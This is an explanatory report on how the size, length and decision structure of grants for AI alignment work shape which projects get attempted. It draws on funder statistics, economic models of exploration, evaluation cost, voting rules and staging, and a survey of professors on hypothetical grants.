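# How the size and structure of grants shape which alignment work gets attempted

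## The forms in which alignment work is funded

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful behaviour. AI companies do a good deal of it, but outside the companies there are seldom customers for work such as proving what a training method can guarantee or running a summer school for potential researchers. The people who do this work therefore depend largely on grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argued that AI companies are well suited to research that needs frontier models and heavy computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of inquiry.

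Grants for alignment range from a few hundred dollars to $160m. They also differ in who decides, how long the applicant waits, and whether the money comes before or after the work. Any of these differences could affect what work people attempt. Someone with salary for five weeks plans differently from someone with salary for three years, and a committee may turn down a proposal that one of its members would have backed alone.

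A micro-grant is under $50,000 and usually goes to one person or a small project. A mid-sized grant is $50,000 to $500,000. A large grant is $500,000 or more and usually goes to an organisation.

### Five forms of funding

Micro-grants mostly come through open calls, which are public invitations to apply. When the funder names the subjects, the call is known as a request for proposals (RFP). BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, gives more micro-grants than any other funder. Its staff award up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity, and according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* page, the form takes about 15 minutes and the decision about five days. By November 2026 BlueDot had awarded $4.3m across 1,359 of these grants, an average of roughly $3,200 each. Most of the money pays for living costs, computing, travel and small events. BlueDot also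 makes larger grants to individuals, and its *Grants* page lists 84 awards, averaging about $63,000, to people moving into the field full-time.

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, budgets to spend at their own discretion, subject to a light check. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund active in 2022, pioneered the model, and Manifund, a platform that publishes its proposals and grants, adopted it in 2023. As Manifund described the procedure at launch, a donor pays into its charity and divides the money among regrantors. A regrantor picks a recipient, usually after a conversation, and writes a public explanation, but doesn't need anyone else to agree that the project is good. Manifund's staff release the money after checking that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. Individuals, non-profits and companies can all receive regrants.

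Manifund (2025) gave each regrantor at least $100,000, suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for early projects, and said that money could arrive within a week of a recommendation. It also said that letting regrantors decide alone encourages more speculative grants, which is plausible, but Manifund is raising money for this model. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2m in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Some regrants are much larger than the suggested range, such as one of $190,000 for a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge. The term "regrant" therefore refers to who chose the grant, regardless of its size.

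Retroactive funding is payment for work after its results are known. The simplest form is a prize, but researchers need income before it is awarded. Impact certificates are meant to solve this problem. They are tradable shares in the credit for a project, which an investor buys early and a funder may buy later if the project succeeds. Manifund ran a round of this kind in 2024 with the blog Astral Codex Ten. Established funds agreed to consider the projects about a year later and to pay for successful projects what they would have granted at the start, divided by the chance of success they would have estimated then. For example, a fund that would have granted $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well would pay $40,000 after it went well.

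In general, for a grant of G and a success probability of p, the payment is G/p. The investor collects it only if the project succeeds, which happens with probability p, so its expected value is p × G/p = G. An investor who paid G for the whole certificate, and who agrees with the fund about p, therefore breaks even on average while carrying all the risk. To gain, the investor must buy for less or judge projects better than the fund does. Any gain remains charitable money, which the investor can direct to another cause but not keep. Project founders who keep some of their shares receive part of the payment. This form of funding remains marginal, and *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund's own account, concludes that the small trials "didn't pan out".

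An institutional grant is one that a foundation, pooled fund or government body makes to an organisation after investigation by staff or a panel. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest source. It mainly uses staff-led grantmaking, in which a funder's own staff find or create grants without an application round. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator identifies a candidate, gets senior staff interested, investigates in depth and then seeks approval. A partner body then carries out legal checks and pays the grant. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time, while one for a complex or multi-year grant takes four to six months. Payment took a further median of 22 days for an American non-profit and 76 for a university abroad, on 2024 figures. Coefficient Giving can also fund individuals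 and companies, and it runs some open calls. Its call on AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2m a year, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

Panels decide other institutional grants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a pooled fund that awards grants of £50,000 to £1m (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*). In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

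The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances with a second donor, allocates grants through the "S-process". Several evaluators state how much they value funding each applicant, and the funders choose how far to follow each evaluator. SFF's main 2026 round closed in April, and SFF published its recommendations at the end of September. To shorten the wait, SFF also has speculation grants, which are fast grants that one person makes ahead of a round. SFF can replenish that person's budget if the round later backs the project. About 40 people hold such budgets, of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, and are effectively regrantors attached to an institutional fund.

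Lab funding is money from AI companies for alignment work, inside the company or through grants, fellowships and computing for outsiders. Inside the company, it pays for salaries and computing time. Managers decide how to allocate it, and the spending leaves no grant record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays its outside fellows $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for computing, and matches them to mentors and to projects in line with its own research priorities. That comes to about $32,000 a month for each fellow, so two months of a fellowship cost more than any micro-grant. Fellows join in cohorts, so the wait depends on when the next cohort starts. OpenAI put $7.5m into the Alignment Project and let the project's existing reviewers choose what to fund. Researchers receive that money as an institutional grant.

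### Who gives how much

The figures below, many of them estimates, come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November 2026. The mean is calculated from the bulletin's totals and counts.

| Funder | 2025 giving | Grants in 2025 | Mean grant | Expected 2026 giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | $1.76m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60m | no count | – | $200m |
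| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 88 | $390,000 | $64m |
| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | $30m | no count | – | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (fast multi-donor fund) | about $15m | no count | – | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences (funder of academic science) | $10m | 27 | $370,000 | $20m |
| Manifund | $5.9m | 144 projects | $41,000 | $8m |
| Long-Term Future Fund (replaced in August 2026 by the Transformative AI Fund) | $1.2m | 20 | $58,000 | $4m |
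| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000 | 17 | $560 | $11m |
| OpenAI Foundation (non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI) | none | none | – | $250m |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled European fund) | no figure | no count | – | $100m |
| Lightcone Commons (S-process platform opened in 2026) | none | none | – | $45m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German foundation) | no figure | no count | – | about $10m |

The 2025 column totals about $566m, of which Coefficient Giving supplied 72%. Coefficient Giving's mean grant was about 43 times as large as Manifund's. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85bn.

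The grant sizes behind these means are highly skewed. Coefficient Giving's grants run from $12,000 to $160m. Its main AI fund listed 75 grants worth $240.6m for 2026, a mean of $3.2m. The public database omits the $160m grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which would raise the mean to $5.3m. Medians would be more representative, but only for funders that publish every grant.

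Some of the money also appears twice, because some grantees make grants of their own. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6m over three years in 2025, and BlueDot also makes grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $1.75m through Manifund in the same year. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant includes a small regranting budget. Double counting complicates estimates of total funding, though Manifund thinks it does not change the big picture. It matters more for a study of the forms funding takes, because the same dollar can leave a foundation as part of a large grant and reach a researcher as a micro-grant.

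Omissions are the most awkward fault because they go beyond a few famous grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) counts more than 200 grants, worth $157m, in technical AI safety alone, while the public list for its entire main AI fund has 189 for that year. The letter's figures imply a mean grant below $800,000, less than half the mean in the table. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the year's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $351m, against $324m in that list. Small grants are missing too, as the Long-Term Future Fund's database lacks about 123 of the 823 grants the fund made over its life. Where a funder publishes nothing, Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, uses a guess instead, and it itemises only 9% of what it attributes to the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

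### Three contrasts, and how to read them from a record

A grant record usually lists the recipient, the amount, the date and a line or two about the grant's purpose. Readers can try to use these details to classify the grant along three contrasts.

The hardest distinction to measure is whether work is risky or incremental. Risky work tries an approach of unknown value (exploration), while incremental work extends one already known to work (exploitation). No funder publishes the odds it gave a project, so the usual proxy is novelty. A first grant to a recipient, or a grant to one that did not exist a year earlier, counts as risky, and a renewal counts as incremental. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, now a large training programme for alignment researchers. By this proxy, that grant correctly counts as risky, and a renewal for MATS today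 would count as incremental. But an established group can spend a renewal on a risky project, and a newcomer can propose a routine replication. With enough years of follow-up, the spread of results is a better measure, because a risky portfolio should contain both more failures and more large successes.

Field-building is work that brings people into alignment or supports them, such as courses, fellowships, offices and events, rather than research itself. A grant's stated purpose often shows which of the two it funds. MATS is harder to classify because its fellows learn research by doing it, and a general support grant may state no purpose beyond keeping the recipient running. Labels supplied by others need checking. AI assigned most of the cause-area tags in Trace, for example, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. The classification of a portfolio can also depend on whether one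 counts grants or dollars. Fifty small research grants and one large grant to a training programme are mostly research by number, but quite possibly mostly field-building by value.

The recipient's name is a first indication of whether a grant is independent or institutional. An independent recipient is a person or small team without a university, company or established non-profit behind it. (OpenAI calls anyone outside the AI companies independent, including a professor with an Alignment Project grant, who would be institutional under the definition used here.) The name can be misleading when a university or a sponsoring charity takes the money on a researcher's behalf. Status can also change, so what counts is the recipient's status on the day of the award. Joseph Bloom, for example, had been working on his own for six months when Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in 2023, and he now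 leads work on model transparency at AISI.

### Treatment and selection

Suppose 60% of projects at a fund making small, quick grants are risky, compared with 20% at a fund making large, slow ones. The grant terms may have changed what recipients did (a treatment effect), who applied and got funded (a selection effect), or both. Splitting the 40-point gap requires knowing what share of the small fund's recipients would have done risky work on the large fund's terms, which nobody observes. If that share were 45%, treatment would account for 15 points (60 minus 45) and selection for 25 (45 minus 20). A donor who copied the small fund's terms but kept the large fund's grantees could not count on the full 40-point increase.

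In real cases, the effect of a grant's form is usually hard to separate from the effect of having money. In October 2023 a Manifund regrantor paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. According to Manifund, Long would otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs. That change is an effect of having money. The effect of the form is the difference between what Long did with a small sum from one person and what he would have done with a committee's grant or a larger one. Selection is easier to spot. BlueDot tells applicants that its own course participants and active members of the field are more likely to get a grant, so its recipients would differ from researchers in general even if the size of its grants changed nobody's plans.

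An ideal experiment would randomise twice. A funder would advertise small, quick grants to one random group of people and large, slow ones to another, then randomly assign the actual terms among the applicants it accepted, so that some people who applied for a small grant received a large one. The treatment effect would be the difference between people who answered the same advertisement but received different terms, and the selection effect would be the difference between people who received the same terms but answered different advertisements. A lone regrantor and a panel could also judge the same proposals, to show what the decision-maker adds. Raters who did not know the terms would score the work some years later.

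Such a trial would be expensive. Detecting a rise in the share of risky projects from 20% to 40%, at conventional levels of statistical significance and power, takes about 80 grants in each group. Eighty grants of $500,000 would cost $40m, and the same budget in the other group would pay for 1,000 grants of $40,000.

Existing evidence covers parts of this design. Economic theory predicts the direction of the effects. Experiments and surveys with scientists and reviewers can vary the funding terms directly, though the money is often hypothetical. Science funders' records follow real careers over many years, but in fields other than alignment. The FTX Future Fund ran several funding channels at once in 2022, so they can be compared with the donor and its aims held constant. Disclosed alignment grants and company programmes show who received money, but seldom who applied and was refused. Trials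 of retroactive payment test whether investors will fund work up front and whether funders will pay for it afterwards. Publication records and follow-ups of grantees show what they went on to do, usually without a comparison group.

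## Theory: why size and structure should matter

Economists have studied grants much less than patents and prizes, as Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) observe in *Designing Scientific Grants*, a survey of the theory. A funder awards a grant before the work begins and can seldom specify what would count as success, because open-ended research has no agreed endpoint. But the funder does control who gets the money, how much, for how long, and whether more will follow. These choices affect the kind of work people attempt through four mechanisms. The numbers in the examples are invented unless the example comes from a named work.

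### Renewal and exploration

A researcher whose next grant depends on this year's results has a reason to pick a project that will produce results this year. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with a worker who has two periods and two methods. The conventional method has a known chance of success. The new method has an unknown chance and at first looks less likely to succeed, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one. Trying the new method first therefore lowers the expected chance of success in the first period but provides information that is useful in the second.

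Suppose a researcher has two years and wants to maximise the total value of the results. A safe project has a 0.6 chance of success each year, and each success is worth 1. A new approach has a 0.3 chance of being good. Its chance of success each year is 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad, and each success is worth 1.5.

The new approach succeeds in year one with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. After a success, the probability that the approach is good rises to 0.27/0.34 = 0.794, so the chance of a second success is 0.794 × 0.9 + 0.206 × 0.1 = 0.735. After a failure, the probability that it is good falls to 0.03/0.66 = 0.045. Another year on the new approach would succeed with probability 0.136 and be worth about 0.2, so the researcher should go back to the safe project, which is worth 0.6.

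| Expected value | Safe project | New approach first |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.34 × 1.5 = 0.51 |
| Year two, following a success | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.34 × 0.735 × 1.5 = 0.375 |
| Year two, following a failure | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.396 |
| **Total if the funder renews only after a success** | **0.96** | **0.885** |
| **Total if the funder guarantees both years** | **1.2** | **1.281** |

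A researcher should play safe if renewal depends on success in the first year, but explore if the funder guarantees both years. This is because someone who explores is more likely to fail in the first year, and so more likely to lose the second year's funding when renewal depends on success.

With these probabilities, exploring is the better plan under a guarantee once a success is worth more than about 1.36, and under conditional renewal once it is worth more than about 1.63. The guarantee therefore changes the better plan only when a success is worth between those two values. Exploring is worthwhile under either arrangement for ideas above that range, and under neither for ideas below it.

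Manso's full model adds an employer who cannot see which method the worker uses, or whether the worker is working at all. Paying for early success then discourages exploration, because the conventional method is more likely to succeed early. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for early success and a lot for later success, and in extreme cases it even pays for early failure. If the employer wants more of a known method, a series of short contracts works as well as one long contract. If the employer wants exploration, short contracts always cost more, and sometimes they can't produce it at any price. Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, and found more innovation under pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

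The threat of being cut off does discourage idleness. In Manso's model, it makes exploration easier to obtain when the worker's main temptation is to do nothing, but harder when the temptation is to play safe. A funder could try to discourage idleness without discouraging exploration by renewing grants based on effort. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder gives every newcomer a first grant, observes whether they put in the effort, and renews only those who did. A researcher who made a real attempt at an idea that failed would keep their funding. But the funder needs someone who can tell a failed attempt from a lack of effort, which is easier for a regrantor who talks to the researcher every month than for a panel reading a final report.

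In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) accept that tolerance of failure makes people bolder, but point out that a tolerant funder gives up the option to stop funding a project. Suppose the funder in the example can pay for 100 years of research and can give any year it saves to a new researcher. With guaranteed terms it supports 50 explorers, who produce 50 × 1.281 = 64. If researchers would still explore knowing they would be cut off after a failure, each would use 1.34 years on average, so the funder could support about 75 of them and get 75 × 0.885 = 66. The funder would therefore prefer exploration without the guarantee, but on those terms researchers would play safe and produce a total of 60.

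Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that funders who commit to tolerating failure will choose less radical projects, for which the option to stop is worth little. In the extreme case, every funder promises tolerance to attract applicants, and nobody funds the most radical ideas. Long grants could therefore encourage grantees to take more risks while leading funders to choose safer projects. The model concerns investors who need a return, and a philanthropist can choose to ignore the cost of losing the option to stop. But if the philanthropist's budget is fixed, money committed to one grantee still can't support others.

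### The cost of evaluation

The average size of a grant is the budget divided by the number of grants, and somebody has to decide on each one. Ten grantmakers who each make 40 decisions a year can decide on 400 applications. If they have $1bn to give and approve everything, the average grant is $2.5m. If they turn down half, it is $5m. Bringing the average down to $40,000, roughly Manifund's level, would mean making 25,000 grants. At the same pace, that would take 625 grantmakers, even if they approved everything.

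So a funder with a lot of money and few staff must make large grants, even if it would prefer small ones. Coefficient Giving's public lists are incomplete but consistent with this. They show the average grant from its main AI fund rising from $1.7m in 2025 to $3.2m in 2026, as its total giving grew quickly.

This is almost entirely a selection effect. A lone researcher can't sensibly spend $2.5m, so the money goes to organisations that can, most of which already exist. The Effective Altruism Forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in…* likewise argued that limited staff capacity made it easy for Coefficient Giving, then under its old name, to miss small, new organisations needing less than $250,000.

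Careful evaluation can also cost more than a small project is worth. A grantmaker who makes 40 decisions a year spends about six working days on each. If a grantmaker costs $1,000 a day, each decision costs $6,000, which is 0.24% of a $2.5m grant, 15% of a $40,000 grant, and nearly twice BlueDot's average rapid grant of $3,200. Carnehl and colleagues explain the general result, from a model by Ben-Porath and co-authors. A funder that would reject an average applicant unseen should check an applicant's claims, and fund the project if they hold up, only when the project is worth more than the cost of checking. Good projects worth less than that go unfunded even though everyone is behaving sensibly.

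One solution is to check fewer applicants. In the version of the model with many similar applicants and one grant, the funder sets a bar, asks applicants to rate themselves, and checks only the applicant with the highest rating above it. If no one's rating is above the bar, the funder picks at random. The more checking costs, the higher the bar should be and the more often the funder should pick at random.

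But light checking attracts weaker applicants. In a model by Adda and Ottaviani, also described by Carnehl and colleagues, researchers know how good their own proposals are and apply only if their chance of winning justifies the effort. Light checking raises the chances of weak proposals relative to strong ones, so more people with weak proposals apply. Unlike a long form, a 15-minute form does not discourage them.

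Long application forms take up applicants' time. According to Carnehl and colleagues, one survey of astronomers found that the average application took 116 hours. With a one-in-five chance of success, that is 580 hours of writing for each award. Nobody would do this for a $3,200 grant, because the expected return would be about $5.50 an hour. The time may not be entirely wasted, though. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports a survey of American professors who spent about seven hours a week on fundraising. Those who planned to spend more time on it did not plan significantly less research, other things being equal. One possible explanation is that writing proposals improves the ideas in them.

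The remaining option is to let other people make the decisions. A large funder can give one large grant to an organisation that makes small ones, as Coefficient Giving does with BlueDot, or divide the money among regrantors. This saves effort only if the new decision-makers' time costs less or they already know the candidates. A regrantor who has worked with someone for a year has done most of the evaluation before that person applies. But regrantors will tend to fund people they already know.

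### Who must agree

Suppose three reviewers give two proposals scores out of 10. The first gets 7, 7 and 7, and the second gets 10, 7 and 3. The averages are 7 and 6.67, so a panel that ranks by average funds the first. If one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get a proposal funded, the panel funds the second because one reviewer gave it a 10.

Whether the panel or the enthusiast is right depends on what the scores mean. If all three reviewers are making noisy estimates of the same thing, averaging cancels the noise and the panel is right. But suppose each reviewer judges a different feature, such as the idea, the person or the route to having an effect, and each extra point doubles the value of that feature. Then the first proposal is worth 2⁷ + 2⁷ + 2⁷ = 384 and the second is worth 2¹⁰ + 2⁷ + 2³ = 1,160, about three times as much, even though its average score is lower.

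*Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) presents a model along these lines. A project's value is the sum of many features, and each committee member sees one of them. If values are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects account for much of the total, an outstanding project probably has one extraordinary feature and several ordinary ones. A majority will often vote it down, while a rule that lets a single champion approve a project will fund it. If values are closer to a bell curve, outstanding projects tend to be good on most features, and majority voting does better.

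Malenko and colleagues also surveyed 35 of the largest American venture capital firms. For the earliest ("seed") investments, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought (the "champion" rule), and another 30% allowed it as long as nobody vetoed the deal. The same firms moved towards majority or unanimous votes for later investments, where returns are less extreme. In a later version of the paper, *Catching outliers*, the firms say they use the champion rule to catch outliers.

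To estimate how much the voting rule matters, Malenko and colleagues simulated a committee of five making 25 investments. The chance that at least one returned ten times its cost was 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with a majority rule and 15% with unanimity. These figures overstate the difference, because they assume that each member's information is independent of the others'. The simulation also compares only ways of voting, and members who shared a goal and told each other everything they knew wouldn't need to vote.

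Champions also have drawbacks. Malenko and colleagues show that champions lose their advantage if members care too much about pet projects. Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray studied judges at a start-up accelerator (summarised in Hacamo 2025, *WashU 2025 Discussion*). Judges working alone gave higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling, and this bias largely disappeared when judges worked in groups. Consensus picked better start-ups on average, although a champion may have been better at finding outliers. The bias is a worry in alignment because the field is small and regrantors and applicants often know one another.

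A more important difference from venture capital is that an alignment project can do harm, whereas an investor can lose only the money invested. The project might publish dangerous information or speed up the development of the systems it was meant to make safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead alone. Each person estimates the project's value with some error, and whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate. If the project is harmful and each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

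In one of their examples, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. It would be 89% with 13 people, the number of regrantors Manifund had in 2025, and 99.9% with the 40 or so people who hold speculation budgets at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In practice, the last two figures are upper bounds, because they assume that everyone looks at the project and nobody confers. But an applicant who is turned down by one funder can usually try another, so N should count everyone in the field who can say yes, including committees.

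Requiring agreement produces the opposite error. Suppose a project has a true value of +1 and a committee of four must approve it unanimously. If each member has an 84% chance of seeing that the project is good, all four approve it only about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without permission has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives their principle little support.

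Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone share their reasoning or, if they can't, require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. If projects are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on an estimate above 1. A higher threshold protects against harm but also loses some of the unusual projects that regranting is supposed to find. It would make more sense to let one person approve a project on its merits and let others veto it only for possible harm. Manifund's staff check is a limited version of this. Most alignment projects have little potential for harm, and the case for letting one person approve them depends on whether their value is heavy-tailed. That seems likely, but it is an assumption borrowed from start-ups.

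### Staging

A funder that can't predict whether a project will work can pay for a small part of it and see what happens. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11m and has a 1% chance of being worth $1bn. Its expected value is $10m, so nobody should invest. Now suppose a preliminary experiment has a 10% chance of good news. After good news the start-up has a 10% chance of success, and after bad news it has none. The overall chance is still 1%, but the investor now spends the $11m only after good news, when the investment is worth $89m (10% of $1bn, minus $11m). That happens one time in ten, so the investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9m for the experiment, which would bring total spending to almost $20m if the news is good.

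The whole gain from starting with a small grant comes from being able to stop if the work goes badly, so small first grants suit work that shows early on whether it is going well. A pilot course can reveal within a few months whether people turn up and learn something, and an experiment on an existing model may produce a result in weeks. But six months of work on a theory of how agents reason may show only that the problem is hard. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that investors move towards industries where experiments are cheap and informative, regardless of where innovation is most needed. A field that runs on micro-grants would probably drift in the same way.

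Staging also requires somebody to pay for the next stage. If there is only a 50% chance that a second funder will appear after good news, the experiment in the example is worth half as much, $4.45m. *Financing Risk and Innovation* models this problem. In the model, investors shift to less innovative firms when they expect money to be scarce later. They could protect a project by funding it fully at the start, but they would lose the option to stop, which is worth most for the most novel projects.

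Funders can get stuck even earlier, when each waits for another to give first. *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken*, a post on the blog Nonprofit AF, calls this "funding chicken". It also describes a related trap, in which an organisation needs a track record to get money and money to build a track record. Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety* lists "funder chicken" among the faults of current AI safety grants.

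Suppose two funders each value a $50,000 pilot at $80,000 and decide whether to pay for it at the same time, without talking. A funder that pays gains $30,000 in value, while a funder that waits gains $80,000 if the other pays and nothing if it doesn't. If each expects the other to pay with probability 3/8, waiting is worth 3/8 × $80,000 = $30,000, the same as paying, so neither has a reason to change its behaviour. Both then wait with probability 5/8 × 5/8, so the pilot goes unfunded 39% of the time even though both want it. With five such funders, this probability rises to 56%, because each has more funders to wait for.

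The deadlock disappears if everyone knows who will go first. Regrantors and speculation grants can provide that first money. The LessWrong post *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that the largest funders are reasonably good at writing the second and third large cheques, so other donors should concentrate on starting new things. This division of labour isn't strict, since MATS got its early grant from the largest funder.

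Under such an arrangement, a micro-grant's main product may be information for the next funder. If so, judging small grants by their average result would be a mistake. A portfolio in which most projects fail could still be good value if later funders notice the few that succeed, but it could be a waste of money if they don't.

### Do large grants free people or tie them down?

These mechanisms give conflicting predictions about large grants. One prediction is that large grants free people to take risks. They usually last longer, and by Manso's argument a longer guarantee favours exploration. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) found that among 222,041 grants to large American research universities, each extra year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding. A large grant can also support several projects at once. A researcher with one project that has a 34%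 chance of success will probably fail, but an organisation with ten such projects, all independent, has less than a 2% chance of failing at every one. It can therefore take on long shots that would be reckless for an individual.

The other prediction is that large grants tie people to existing plans. A funder that spends months investigating a grant of several million dollars needs a plan to investigate, and the easiest plan to defend is more of what has already worked. The organisation then hires people to carry out the plan, which makes it harder to drop quickly than it would be for someone with $10,000 and no staff. The organisation also needs another large grant to keep paying those people, which brings back the pressure of renewal on a bigger scale.

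There is some support for both predictions. Companies that receive a windfall tend to explore more, whereas the professors surveyed by Myers and Tham leaned towards expanding existing projects when offered larger hypothetical grants. Both predictions could be right if longer grants make people freer to explore and larger ones make them less so. Testing this would require varying length and size separately, for example by comparing $300,000 over three years with $300,000 over one year and with $3m over three years. Length and size may also have little effect on what a given researcher does, and the terms of a grant may matter mainly by changing who applies, which is the conclusion Myers and Tham favour.

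## Experiments and surveys with scientists and reviewers

### Hypothetical grants for 4,175 professors

Myers and Tham tested directly whether the size and length of a grant change what its recipient does. A trial with real money would have cost too much, since the median grant at the universities they studied is $300,000 over three years, so they surveyed professors about hypothetical grants. In 2022 and 2023 they emailed 131,672 professors, picked at random from the roughly 150 American universities with the largest research budgets. Only 3.3% completed the survey, but those who did closely resembled the rest in their grants and publications. The final sample was 4,175 professors who did at least some research, in fields from engineering to history. Their average age was 49, and 59% had tenure.

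Each professor imagined receiving a grant for research of any kind. The grant had a random amount, one of five values between $100,000 and $2m, and a random length of two to ten years. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible. Because everyone had to pick exactly two, the answers show how the terms of the grant affect which changes professors prioritize, but not whether they would do more research overall.

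The table converts Myers and Tham's estimates into the effect of doubling a grant's length or amount, in percentage points.

| Change in research | Share choosing it | Doubling the length | Doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
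| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Myers and Tham test ten effects, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. Three remain significant after they correct for this. Longer grants and larger grants both make professors less concerned with speed, and larger grants also push them towards expanding what they already do. The shift away from less related projects as grants grow is not significant after the correction (p = 0.12), so the study provides only weak evidence that small grants encourage people to explore.

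The effects are small even at the extremes. Raising a grant from $100,000 to $2m would increase the share of professors expanding ongoing projects by about 8 percentage points and reduce the share trying less related ones by about 5. Funders seldom change their terms that much, and a change of 15% to 30% changes choices by only 1 or 2 points. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has an award that is roughly 30% longer and 15% smaller than its standard grant. Myers and Tham estimate that receiving this award instead of the standard grant would change the probability that a researcher chooses a given strategy by about one point.

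Tenure makes a bigger difference. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, as Manso's model of guaranteed funding would predict, but had no such effect on untenured professors. For a doubling of grant length, the two groups' responses differed by about 7 points. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors' performance reviews don't follow the grant's schedule, so a few more years of funding don't make failure any safer.

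Professors, unlike companies, put extra money into existing work, possibly because a new project needs people who are hard to find, such as a postdoctoral researcher with unusual skills. A small sum is enough to try the idea, but more money wouldn't make those people easier to find. Consistent with this, as the hypothetical grant grew, the professors allocated a smaller share to other people's salaries and a larger share to their own salary and training.

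### The price of an extra year

In a separate exercise, each professor compared two grants from an anonymous donor. One ran for two to five years and had a stated amount. The other ran for six to ten years, and the professor filled in the amount that would make it equally attractive. Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years is proportional to Aᵞ × D¹⁻ᵞ, where γ (between 0 and 1) is higher the more a professor cares about money relative to time. The answers imply that γ is about 0.77.

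The average short grant was $782,000 over 3.5 years. Extending it to 4.5 years would leave its value unchanged if the amount were multiplied by (3.5/4.5)^(0.23/0.77), or about 0.93. The typical professor would give up 7% of the money, about $57,000, for the extra year. Excluding the people keenest on longer grants lowers this to between $34,000 and $54,000, so $50,000 is a reasonable round figure, but only for grants of about this size. By the same formula, a third year on a two-year grant of $100,000 is worth about $12,000.

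Professors differed in how much they valued time. Myers and Tham divided them into five groups using characteristics such as age, tolerance of risk and dependence on expensive inputs. An extra year was worth $71,000 to the group that cared most about time and $44,000 to the group that cared most about money. A funder offering longer, smaller grants would presumably attract different applicants from one offering shorter, larger grants. Myers and Tham think, for this reason and because the effects on strategy were small, that grant design probably matters more through who applies than through how it changes recipients' research.

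A funder that lengthens grants to make recipients bolder may attract more cautious applicants, because cautious professors put a higher value on time. This selection effect would offset some or all of the treatment effect on recipients' risk-taking.

The evidence for selection is indirect, however. The survey did not involve real grant applications, and Myers and Tham did not estimate how much a change in terms would alter a funder's applicants, or whether the new applicants would do different work. They found small treatment effects and varied preferences, which are consistent with a large selection effect.

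Myers and Tham presented an earlier version in July 2023 that had the same main results. It covered 3,281 professors, none of them in the humanities. The study does not seem to have been published in a journal, since an economics index still listed it as a preprint in March 2026.

### From professors to alignment researchers

A survey by Fast Grants seems to contradict these small effects. Fast Grants funded Covid-19 research in 2020, often within days of an application. When it later surveyed its recipients, 78% said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

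The surveys' questions differed, though. Fast Grants asked scientists about lifting the restrictions on all their existing funding, whereas every hypothetical grant in Myers and Tham's survey already had no restrictions on subject. Both results could be right if restrictions matter more than size or length. If so, $50,000 for a named project would have quite a different effect from $50,000 to work on whatever seems best, even though grant records would show the same amount for both.

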